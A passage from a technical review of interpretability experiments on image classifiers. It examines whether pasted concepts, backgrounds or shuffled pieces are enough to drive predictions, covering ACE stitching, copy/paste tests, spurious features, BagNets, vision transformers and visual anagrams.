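The draft's caption attributes the most quoted successes to basketball jerseys and lionfish patterns, but the draft also reports that the wooden floor is important for "basketball" and the background reef for "lionfish". If the floor and the reef are among the top four concepts, the stitched images contain pieces of them too, and the "basketball" prediction may depend on both the jersey and the floor. The result still supports the weaker claim that a handful of high-ranked features can be enough together when nothing connects them. Testing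 each concept alone, and then each group of three, would show which ones the predictions depend on.

The draft's rates may be slightly too high because it tried different numbers of concepts and kept the best for each class. The highest of several noisy rates tends to overstate the true one. If five options all had a true rate of 40%, the highest measured rate would average about 46% with 100 images each. The draft mentions cross-validation, which avoids this problem if the number of concepts was chosen on one set of images and the rate was measured on another. The published version avoids it by using four concepts throughout.

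### The missing control

The published paper compares the stitched images only with the incorrect chance level. It uses random and reversed orders of concepts as comparisons only in the separate test on photographs. None of the three reviewers of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper asked for a control, and one especially liked the figure of stitched images and wanted it to be more prominent.

The draft's figure of about 1% for low-ranked concepts partly fills the gap. (The text says these images used the bottom five concepts, but a caption says four.) It makes it much less of a worry that blank backgrounds and cut edges produce the target class by themselves, because low-ranked segments have the same background and the same kind of edges but almost never produce that class.

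Low-ranked concepts are a weak control for the ranking here, as in the test on photographs, because they are often scenery. Random pieces of a zebra might trigger a "zebra" prediction as often as the four concepts that TCAV ranks highest. If so, the trigger rates would still be correct, but they would not support the importance scores.

*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes a simple check on faithfulness measures, which are meant to score how well an explanation matches the network. An explanation built from random concepts should score worse than a real one. Earlier measures that approximate the network with a surrogate model fail this check. Stitching runs the network itself, so this failure doesn't carry over directly, but the failure shows why a high score means little unless we know how random concepts would score.

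### Replications and variants

No one appears to have published a replication of the stitching test on another network or dataset. The instructions for the code that Ghorbani and colleagues released explain how to extract and score concepts but do not mention stitching, which probably made replication harder. The trigger rates therefore come from one group's tests of one network, reported in two versions of one paper.

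Researchers have reused the rest of ACE more widely than the stitching test. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) applied it to five networks that classify images of skin tissue. They added biases to the training data and checked whether ACE's concepts revealed them. This tests whether the explanations help find faults, which they can do even if no concept is sufficient for a prediction. The researchers also found the concepts less intuitive in some of these settings than in everyday photographs.

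In the nearest variant, Ge and colleagues edited concept patches inside photographs. They trained a small network to imitate a classifier's decisions from the concepts in an image and their positions, and used it to identify the concept responsible for an error. In one example, Xception, another ImageNet network, labelled a fire engine as an ambulance. Replacing the patch around the wheels with a better one from another fire engine corrected the prediction.

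They repeated this on 119 images that Xception had misclassified, and included the kind of comparison that the stitching experiment lacks.

| Edit | Images still misclassified | Images corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches in place of the poor concepts | 117 | 2 |
| Good concepts swapped for other good ones | 115 | 4 |
| Edits guided by the imitating network | 5 | 114 |

The contrast shows that the content of a patch matters, not just the pasting. It is weaker evidence of how often a concept works on average, because the guided edits come from a model trained to predict Xception's output, which makes them more like a search for a patch that works than a random draw from a concept. Ge and colleagues also attribute 108 of the 119 errors to a combination of poor concepts and poor spatial relations, so the corrections don't isolate what the patches contribute.

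In a separate test, they moved the wheels of a fire engine into the sky. The imitating network then gave lower scores to the spatial relations between the wheels and the other parts, as one would hope. But they show only two such examples and don't report how often Xception's own prediction changed.

All these edits also start from photographs of the target class. The misclassified fire engine still has its ladder, bumper and outline, so new wheels need to supply only the last bit of evidence. A concept pasted into a photograph of something else would lack this other evidence.

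## Concepts in photographs of something else

Pasting a concept into a photograph of another class, called a host image, tests whether the concept is enough for a prediction when the rest of the picture favours a different class. The host image already contains strong evidence for its own class, which the target class has to outscore. The stitching experiment could not test this because it placed concepts on a blank image, which contains no evidence for a competing class.

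The host photograph can also contain evidence for the target class. A photograph of a grey whale, for example, shows open sea and a large grey body, which are also evidence for "great white shark", so a pasted concept needs to add only what is missing. A concept that doesn't produce the target prediction on a blank image can therefore produce it in a well-chosen host.

Every patch also covers something. If it hides the whale's head, the score for "grey whale" falls, and "great white shark" may win whatever the patch shows. A fair measure of the concept's effect subtracts the trigger rate of a matched control patch:

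$$\Delta_D(c,t) = \Pr_{u \sim D}\big[f(u \text{ with } c \text{ pasted}) = t\big] - \Pr_{u \sim D}\big[f(u \text{ with } c' \text{ pasted}) = t\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of host photographs and $c'$ is a control patch with the same size, shape, position and kind of edge as the concept but unrelated content. The subtraction removes hosts that the network already labels as the target and hosts where any patch would have produced that label. Few published experiments include this control.

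They start from other kinds of explanation, use them to predict which feature should change the output, and test that prediction by pasting. None of them pastes ACE's top-ranked concepts either.

### Baseballs, igloos and traffic lights

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They collected activations from a million training images, arranged them on a map with similar ones close together, and generated a picture for each region to show what the activations there represent. They also estimated how strongly each region supports each class.

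Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" on the map revealed a feature that appeared to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Pasting in a small baseball changed the top prediction to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

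Some invented scores show how both results can arise.

| Pasted into the whale photograph | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 9 | 2 | Grey whale |
| Small patch of noise | 10 | 9 | 2 | Grey whale |
| Small baseball | 10 | 11 | 7 | Great white shark |
| Large baseball | 8 | 13 | 15 | Baseball |

The small baseball covers part of the whale, which lowers the whale score by 2 points, and it adds 2 points for "great white shark" and 5 for "baseball". On a blank image, the classifier would therefore predict "baseball", by 5 points to 2. It predicts "great white shark" here only because the whale photograph already has 9 points for that class. In another photograph, where the whale score starts at 10.5, even the noise patch would lower it to 8.5, below the 9 points for "great white shark", so the baseball's content would not be responsible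 for the change.

Carter and colleagues then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the host class. The patches changed the prediction to the target in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared every patch with a patch of random noise to check that its effect didn't come only from hiding the original object. The 2 in 5 is a raw trigger rate, so the effect $\Delta$ is that rate minus the rate for noise. They also warn that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch. Noodles, for example, were less effective at turning "frying pan" into "wok".

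The same map suggests why a single part often isn't enough to produce the predicted class. At a middle layer, the evidence for "fireboat" comes from windows, cranes and water. The windows strongly support "fireboat", but they support "streetcar" even more, so pasting only windows into a neutral scene would be more likely to produce a prediction of "streetcar".

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, based their predictions on single neurons. Their ResNet-18 network classifies scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They described each neuron in its last convolutional layer with a logical formula over labelled concepts, such as "water or river, and not blue", choosing the formula whose image regions best overlap the regions where the neuron is most active. The overlap is modest, with a Jaccard similarity (1 for a perfect match) that averages 0.099 even for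 formulas with ten concepts, so a test on the network's output is a useful check on the descriptions.

One neuron that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit did not work in all three other networks they tried (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161), which suggests the effect is specific to one network. Recolouring the water in a swimming hole to blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in many of the networks. This edit removes a feature of the original class, so it is closer to a test of necessity.

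Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted pictures and found that the model usually kept its original prediction when the picture was too small. Above that size, the igloo worked quite reliably, but a picture meant to change the prediction for a street to "fire escape" worked less reliably. These are individual photographs chosen as demonstrations, so they don't show how often adding an igloo to a corridor would change the prediction in general. Mu and Andreas caution against treating a neuron's description as causal proof.

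In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to create patches that push ResNet50's classification of bee photographs towards "fly". They noticed that the patches contained coloured circles, and guessed that the network would classify a bee with colourful balls as a fly. To test this with an ordinary object, they pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

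The paper shows the six host photographs, out of 50, in which the target's confidence rose most. For most examples, the researchers also tried up to ten natural patches. Successes selected this way show that a combination can work, but its average effect could be much smaller. The generated patches also looked different when the hosts were traffic lights instead of bees, although the target was "fly" both times. What must be added to make the network predict "fly" evidently depends on what is already in the photograph.

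A concept such as a wheel or a jersey, pasted into another photograph at this size, may fail to produce the target prediction because it is too small. In a baseline from the same experiments, Casper and colleagues shrank real photographs of the target class to one sixteenth of the host image's area and pasted them in. The patch usually contained the entire target object, yet the average confidence in the target was 0.0024, which means that at most about one paste in 200 brought it to 50% or more. Before concluding that a concept is insufficient, a study should therefore paste in the whole object at the same scale and check whether that succeeds.

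### SNAFUE: an automated search

Examples made by hand can't show how common such features are, because people choose which ones to try. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the choice in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They ran their program, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), on ResNet18. For a given host class and target class, it searches 265,457 natural images for the ones whose activations most resemble those of synthetic patches that already push the model's predictions for host images towards the target class. It then tests 300 candidates on 50 photographs of the host class and keeps ten. SNAFUE reproduced all nine earlier ImageNet examples that its developers knew of, including those of Carter and colleagues.

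The main experiment paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as host, with the five target classes that the network most readily confuses with it, giving 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches. The developers defined a patch's success rate as the share of host images labelled as the target with the patch, minus the share labelled that way without it. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached that rate in 963 of the 5,000 pairs.

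The 6.9% is the share of patches that pass a threshold, so it isn't comparable with the trigger rates for stitched images. It also covers only patches the program had already selected as the best ten of 300 candidates, and a natural image chosen at random would do far worse. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the same host photographs were apparently used both to choose the patches and to score them, which favours patches that happened to suit those 50.

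The patch hides about 15% of the picture, and subtracting the rate for unpatched hosts doesn't account for this. When the network easily confuses two classes, hiding that much of the original object might sometimes be enough to change the prediction. But it would have to do so for half the hosts, with the patch in random positions, so it probably explains only a few of the 3,451 successes.

The search program discards any candidate patch that, when shown alone, leads the network to rank the target among its ten likeliest classes. So none of the surviving patches is sufficient for the target by itself, even when it fills the frame. Each of the 3,451 successes is a feature that fails alone but works in a particular kind of photograph. For instance, adding a picture of a cat to a photograph of an envelope makes the network label the envelope a carton, though the cat alone is not sufficient for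 that label. Casper and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training data, presumably photographs of cats sitting in boxes.

They also cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs, rather than searching for surprising features, and screened them just as strictly. Of these patches, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time, only about one and a half times the rate for pieces of something else, which shows how hard the test is.

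Patches succeeded far less often when host and target were unrelated. The researchers used ten classes of clothing as hosts and ten classes from road traffic, such as fire engines and street signs, as targets. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded at least half the time, compared with 69 in 1,000 for confusable classes. However, 54% of the patches worked on at least one host photograph, so a striking example is easy to find even where the average effect is almost zero.

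A successful patch can also leave it unclear which feature changed the prediction. The patches that change it from redbone to vizsla, both brown dog breeds, contain various mixtures of brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. The experiment shows that a whole patch can be enough to change the prediction in the photograph it is added to, but the features have to be tested separately to find out which ones are responsible.

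### Features planted on purpose

Nobody knows beforehand which features are sufficient for an ordinary network's predictions. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by retraining a ResNet50 so that chosen features would produce chosen wrong answers. Some of these features produce the wrong answer in any photograph, and others only in photographs of one class.

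| Feature | Works in | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji patch | Any photograph | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish patch | Any photograph | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star patch | Wallets only | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry patch | Red wolves only | Goose | 92.0% |

The rates in the table are nearly the same for both kinds. The researchers deliberately trained the network to ignore strawberries in some photographs, but an experimenter would discover this only by pasting strawberries into a variety of photographs. One who used only photographs of red wolves would measure 92% and might conclude that a strawberry is enough to make the network predict "goose".

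They blurred the edges of the patches during training so that the network could not learn to respond to a sharp border. They also trained the network to respond to four features that occur naturally in photographs, without pasting anything in. For example, it was trained to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". These triggers worked much less often, between 30.8% and 42.8% of the time. Real forks vary in size, angle and lighting far more than copies of one patch do, which may account for much of the difference. A high trigger rate for a standard patch could therefore overstate how often the same feature is enough to produce the prediction in ordinary pictures.

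Casper and colleagues also used the patches to test explanation methods. They ran 16 heatmap methods on an image containing a planted patch and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's outline. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Ranking by importance can therefore miss a feature known to be sufficient.

### Whole objects in other scenes

The gap between related and unrelated classes in SNAFUE may come from its use of fragments. The benchmark *ImageNet-OOC1k* helps test this because its images contain whole pasted objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery, and placed objects from other classes in the empty scenes. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks like Inception-V3, Vision Transformers (which process an image as a sequence of small squares)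 and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with text.

To measure how related an object and a scene are, they used the weights in the last layer of a classifier, which contains one list of weights, $u_i$, for each class $i$. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

so classes whose weights point in similar directions are close together. They averaged a rescaled version of this distance over ten networks. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose top prediction is the pasted object's class, fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most related scenes and the least related ones. The decline appeared in all 35 models and remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve, so what counts here is relatedness as image networks represent it.

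Complete objects therefore keep most of their influence on the prediction in an unrelated scene, whereas SNAFUE's natural patches lost nearly all of theirs. Part of the reason must be that fragments carry less evidence than complete objects. But the two results can't be compared directly, because Bersch and colleagues first removed the original objects from their scenes, while SNAFUE's host images still contained them. Pasting the same concepts into host images with and without the original object would show how much of the lost influence is due to that object and how much to its surroundings.

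In a minority of the scenes, more often ones with human-made surroundings, accuracy was higher for objects less related to the scene. In nature scenes, it was usually higher for more related objects, perhaps because these scenes look more alike and create a stronger expectation of what belongs in them.

### Backgrounds with the object removed

A background can also be a concept, like the grass that ACE scored higher than parts of the European gallinule. The natural way to test whether a background is enough for a prediction is to remove the object and run the network on what remains.

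Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. They cut out the box around each object and filled the hole with repeated strips of the background. They avoided using a generative network to fill it, because a network that has learned what usually sits on a flower might paint an insect back in.

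Networks trained on the nine groups still named the right group for 41.5% to 45.7% of these pictures, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Networks trained on the full 1,000 classes did so for only 11.9% to 20.7%. ResNet-50, which appears in both sets of networks, scored 43.6% and 17.8%. Sufficiency evidently depends on the training task as well as on the picture. The researchers found that neither finer classes nor more training data explained much of the difference.

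The lower figures may not be as close to chance as they look. An ImageNet network can also output one of about 630 classes outside the nine groups, an answer that presumably counts as a mistake. If so, uniform guessing over all 1,000 classes would be right about 4.1% of the time. Some of these answers can also be sensible, such as "lakeside" for a picture of a lake with the duck removed.

Some of the accuracy comes from the filled-in box, which reveals the object's rough size and shape, rather than from the scenery. To estimate how much, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black, so that it could learn nothing from backgrounds. It still scored about 23% on the pictures with the object removed. Another network, trained with randomly swapped backgrounds, scored about 15%.

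They also combined objects with backgrounds from other groups, in effect a pasting experiment with the background as the concept. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine groups output "insect" for up to 52% of objects that weren't insects, but most insect backgrounds had much less effect. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background from another group made the network output the background's group. That figure gives little information about how strongly a typical background affects the output.

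Their average-case comparison includes a matched control. Both sets of pictures show an object pasted onto a background from another photograph, but the background comes from the same group as the object in one set and from a random group in the other. Because the cutting and pasting are the same, the difference in accuracy is due to the background's content. This difference was 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points for those trained on nine groups. Backgrounds therefore affect accuracy on average, but the object usually determines the prediction.

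The newer models tested by Bersch and colleagues also get considerable information about a missing object from the scene around it. Six representative models predicted the object's exact class, out of 1,000, in 13.3% of cases on average. Across all 35 models, the right class was among the top five predictions up to about 40% of the time, with the highest values for BEiT (a Vision Transformer) and ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network). About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one, roughly nine times as many as a comparison with shuffled labels would predict.

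These scenes look more natural than tiled strips, which may help the models. But the researchers filled the holes with a generative network, which Xiao and colleagues had avoided. People supervised the process and should have noticed a repainted bird, but they may have missed a faint trace of one. The 13.3% is therefore probably an upper estimate of what the backgrounds themselves provide. Even at that figure, the background is not enough for the models to predict the exact class in most photographs.

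### A bird feeder without a hummingbird

Removing an object from a photograph always leaves a region that has to be filled in. One can avoid this by finding photographs that contain the associated feature but never contained the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet. They call a feature spurious if it tends to appear with a class and the classifier has learned to use it as evidence for that class. A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

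Write $C_k$ for all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ for all images that contain the feature. The relevant trigger rate is then

$$\Pr_{u \sim S \setminus C_k}\big[f(u) = k\big]$$

where $S \setminus C_k$ means images with the feature and without the object. For "hummingbird" the feature is a bird feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

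To find such features, they broke each class score of a ResNet50 into components that vary between the training images of the class. They used a version trained to resist tiny misleading changes to its input, because pictures generated from such networks are easier to recognise. For each component, they adjusted a plain grey image to increase that component. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, and the network still classified it as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder was a strong candidate. This step is close to a test on a blank background, with a synthetic picture in place of a cut-out segment.

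A person then looked at the ten most promising components of every class, along with the training photographs that most activated each one, and a second person checked the choices. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 classes. These numbers count human judgements about components, and real photographs test sufficiency more directly. Neuhaus and colleagues collected pictures from the web that contained the feature but no object of the class, and four ImageNet models, including ordinary ones not trained for robustness, still predicted that class. For example, all four classified a feeder with no hummingbird as "hummingbird".

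Pictures of bees on a feeder were also classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class and the bees are clearly visible. The feeder outweighs the evidence for "bee", as a feature successfully pasted into an image does, but these photographs are unedited. Similarly, fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, but more of the training images with jets show fireboats, so a classifier can label a fountain as a fireboat.

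These photographs are the most natural evidence that part of a scene can be enough for a prediction without the object, but they are weaker evidence about which part is responsible. A feeder usually hangs in a garden in front of blurred green leaves, as it does in the training photographs of hummingbirds, so the prediction might depend on the leaves as well as the feeder. The researchers also used their components to find the web photographs, which favours pictures where the feature is especially strong. The results are therefore better evidence that such photographs exist for many classes than of how often a randomly chosen photograph of a feeder would be classified as "hummingbird".

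Editing the photographs would help separate the feeder's effect from the garden's. If painting the feeder out of the same photographs removed the "hummingbird" prediction, and covering an equal area of leaves did not, the feeder would be necessary for the prediction in those pictures. Pasting the feeder into photographs of gardens without one, and of kitchens and streets, would show whether it is sufficient there and how much its effect depends on the leaves.

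## Whether pieces suffice without their arrangement

Ghorbani and colleagues scattered segments over a blank image, which kept the pieces but discarded their relative positions. A patch of zebra skin loses nothing this way, because the pattern has no parts that need to line up. In a carousel, the parts do need to line up, with lights along the canopy and poles below it. If a network still output "carousel" when the lights and poles were scattered, the reason would differ from the zebra's. Lights and poles each fit several classes, but few classes have both, regardless of where they appear in the picture.

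Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can classify images only by their pieces, regardless of how they are arranged.

### A network that adds up patches

Their BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50. Many filters in an ordinary convolutional network combine each location with its neighbours, so after enough layers a single activation depends on a large part of the picture. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these filters with ones that use a single location. Each activation in the last convolutional layer then depends on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide of a picture 224 pixels wide.

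A BagNet makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It converts each patch into 2,048 numbers that describe the patch's content.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, converts these numbers into one score per class.
3. The network averages the scores of all patches, class by class. The averages are the logits.
4. The usual final step converts the logits into probabilities.

In symbols, the logit of class $k$ is

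$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k \cdot \phi(p_i)$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_N$ are the patches, $\phi$ gives a patch's 2,048 numbers and $w_k$ holds the classifier's weights for class $k$. The formula contains no positions, so exchanging two patches leaves every logit unchanged.

With 17-pixel patches, the right class was among the top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, which matches AlexNet, the network that popularized deep learning in computer vision. With 33-pixel patches, it was 87.6%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) gives the stricter top-1 accuracy for all three patch sizes.

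| Patch width | Share of the picture in one patch | Top prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% |

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* that an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% accuracy. This is about 15 points higher than the largest BagNet, and the gap roughly measures how much a network gains from using anything wider than 33 pixels. That gain includes the effect of large single parts as well as arrangement, so arrangement probably accounts for less than 15 points. ACE's coarsest segments average about three times the area of the largest BagNet patch, so a stitched image can contain larger intact structures than any BagNet uses.

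### Why such a network must accept a stitched image

Suppose a simplified BagNet divides each picture into separate patches. A patch of lights scores 6 for "carousel" and 8 for "spotlight". A patch with a pole scores 5 for "carousel" and 7 for "flagpole". All other scores, including those of blank patches, are zero. Every picture has the same number of patches, so adding the patch scores ranks the classes in the same order as averaging them.

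| Patches in the picture | Carousel | Spotlight | Flagpole | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lights and two poles, in their proper places | 22 | 16 | 14 | Carousel |
| The same four patches, scattered | 22 | 16 | 14 | Carousel |
| Four lights | 24 | 32 | 0 | Spotlight |
| Four poles | 20 | 0 | 28 | Flagpole |

Neither lights nor poles alone are enough for the prediction, but together they are enough in any arrangement. For zebra skin, a single patch is enough if each patch scores 9 for "zebra" and 4 for "tiger", and adding more patches only increases the difference.

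In general, write $s_k(p_i)$ for the score that patch $p_i$ gives to class $k$. The network outputs the target class $t$ whenever

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[s_t(p_i) - s_k(p_i)\big] > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k$$

If the segments satisfy this condition in one layout, they satisfy it in every layout. Brendel and Bethge illustrate this with a picture of five unconnected wheels, which would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

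The output of a real BagNet differs slightly from this sum because its patches overlap. Some patches straddle the edge of a pasted segment, and their content changes when the segment moves.

### Signs that ordinary networks do something similar

BagNets do fairly well on ImageNet without using arrangement. To test whether networks that can use arrangement do so, Brendel and Bethge studied VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They used a texture synthesis program that starts from random noise and adjusts the picture until certain statistics of the network activations it produces match those of a photograph. For each pair of features in a layer, the program multiplies their activations at every location and adds up the products. The sum measures how strongly the two features occur together but not where. The resulting picture has the photograph's local patterns in a jumbled layout.

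VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1% on the original photographs and 79.4% on the jumbled versions, which people found much harder to recognise. This is strong evidence that VGG-16 rarely needs the overall layout, but the finding may not extend to other networks. The program that jumbled the photographs matches statistics of VGG's own activations, so it preserves the kind of information VGG computes. Brendel and Bethge note that the same method doesn't work for ResNet and DenseNet architectures, for reasons that nobody fully understands.

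Another experiment tested whether distant parts of a picture affect the output independently. Researchers replaced spaced-out patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate changes in the class score add up exactly to the joint change. In VGG-16, they nearly did when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but the match was worse in deeper, more accurate networks. The comparison did not include Inception-V3, the network used in the stitching experiment, so the VGG-16 results may not hold for it.

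In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, on 40 black silhouettes, which keep an object's shape but remove its surface. The right class was among the network's top five predictions for 20 of them. When the researchers drew only the outlines of the same shapes, the number fell to 3.

Baker and colleagues then altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. First they rearranged the parts of each object, such as a camel or a violin, while keeping most of the local contours. VGG-19 still ranked the right class in its top five for five of the six, and for the sixth, a shirt, its top five included "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second named only 23% of them correctly. In the second test, the researchers kept the overall shape but made the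 contour jagged. People still named 92% correctly, but VGG-19 got none of the six right.

Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have no access to global shape, but their evidence supports a weaker claim, that VGG-19 can often do without it. With five successes in six, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is 44% to 97%. VGG-19 also gave the right class 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the parts were in their proper places. Some of that difference may come from new contours where the parts were cut, but some could come from the change in arrangement.

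### Shuffled patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers might be expected to rely more on arrangement, since they can relate any two parts of a picture directly. They divide a 224-pixel picture into 196 squares and attach a position code to each. Without these codes, the order of the squares would not affect the network's output.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, cut ImageNet photographs into grids of squares, shuffled the squares and measured the accuracy of several networks. DeiT models, a family of transformers trained on ImageNet, kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks. Shuffling affected a transformer trained without position codes even less, and that transformer still classified unshuffled photographs reasonably well. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the codes add only limited information about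 the image's structure.

Shuffling lowers ResNet-50's accuracy more, but this doesn't show that ResNet-50 uses arrangement more, because shuffling also creates sharp borders between squares that don't belong together. In another experiment, Naseer and colleagues blacked out half the squares at random and left the others in place. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50, was right 70% of the time, but ResNet-50 was right only 0.1% of the time. The remaining squares had kept their positions, so lost arrangement can't explain ResNet-50's low accuracy.

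A similar problem affects failures on stitched images. Naseer and colleagues shrank whole photographs to 128 pixels and placed them in a corner of a black 224-pixel image. The parts kept their relative positions, yet ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 5.4%, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S. A convolutional network may therefore fail on small pieces against a blank background for reasons unrelated to how they are arranged.

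How well a model tolerates shuffling also depends on its training. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models on stylised photographs, which are repainted so that surface texture no longer indicates the class. Shuffling reduced these models' accuracy about as much as, or more than, that of a ResNet trained the same way.

### Networks that do register arrangement

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether networks distinguish a proper layout from a jumbled one. They used the texture synthesis method to make two jumbled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs. For each set of three pictures, they compared the activation vectors from the network's final layer and counted the picture least similar to the other two as the network's choice. The correct choice is the original photograph, which random guessing would pick a third of the time.

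| Network or group | Training | Original picked out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised photographs | 52.6% |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 54.8% |
| ViT-B (DINO) | Photographs without labels | 74.9% |
| ViT-B (MAE) | Filling in hidden parts of photographs | 93.7% |
| People | None for this task | 85.5% |

The three ViT-B networks have the same architecture, so training accounts for the large differences between them. A network trained to fill in missing squares needs to represent what belongs where, while one trained only to name the object often doesn't. Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to assign jumbled pictures to classes of their own. It then picked out the original 98.6% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 77.7%, no better than the 78.1% of a ResNet-50 trained with stylised pictures instead.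 Convolutional networks can evidently learn to detect layout, but doing so adds little to their accuracy on ImageNet.

These percentages describe only the activations, which could differ greatly between a jumbled owl and a proper owl even if the network outputs "owl" for both. The two synthetic pictures may also share faint traces of the program that made them, which would help a network tell them from the photograph without using the photograph's layout.

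Doshi and colleagues avoided both problems with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. To make a pair, an image generator starts from noise and refines one picture in both orders at once, until each order shows the intended animal. The 72 pairs cover nine animals, and a network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly.

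A network that only added up scores for the 16 pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero. Guessing at random among nine animals would succeed on about one pair in 81.

| Network | Training | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets (three sizes) | Labelled photographs | 1 to 4 of 72 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 12 of 72 (16.7%) |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 17 of 72 (23.6%) |
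| DINOv2-B/14 | Photographs without labels | 44 of 72 (61.1%) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 56 of 72 (77.8%) |

BagNets can score slightly above zero because some of their patches cross the borders between pieces, and because Doshi and colleagues trimmed the edges of each picture, which removes different strips in the two orders. ResNet-50's 12 pairs are harder to explain this way, and in at least some of them the way the pieces fit together must have changed the network's prediction. The cause may be neighbouring pieces that join to form an ear or a muzzle, rather than the layout of the whole animal.

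Doshi and colleagues have evidence that longer distances matter for DINOv2. In the middle layers, blocking each small square of the picture from exchanging information with squares more than one or two steps away made the score drop sharply, while blocking only the nearby exchanges had little effect. Blocking the distant exchanges made less difference to the ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs, which already relied less on arrangement.

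SigLIP and that ViT-B/16 have almost the same top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, 75.0% and 76.4%, so a network's accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to whether it uses arrangement. But a low anagram score is less informative than a high one. The anagrams look like dark paintings on a grey background, and a network trained only on photographs may fail on them because of their style. Testing each network on unconstrained paintings of the nine animals in the same style would help determine whether a low score comes from the style or from not using arrangement.

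### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have been tested less directly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed an expected part from a familiar object and asked ten such models about it. The models often reported the missing part as present. This fits the idea that a few pieces are enough for a model to identify the object and infer the rest, but the study removed parts rather than rearranging them.

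*Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* (2026) reports a pilot in which two Gemma 4 models were shown an intact picture alongside scattered square pieces and asked whether the pieces matched it. In half the cases, one piece had been replaced with a copy of another. Under each of eight combinations of model and settings, the model distinguished the correct set from the altered one in at most one of four pairs. In six of the eight, it rejected every set, including the correct ones, so the pilot mostly shows a bias towards answering "no".

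*JigShape* (2026) tests whether models can return shuffled jigsaw pieces to their places. A model that does this well might still ignore the pieces' positions when it only has to name the object.

### What scattered pieces can establish about arrangement

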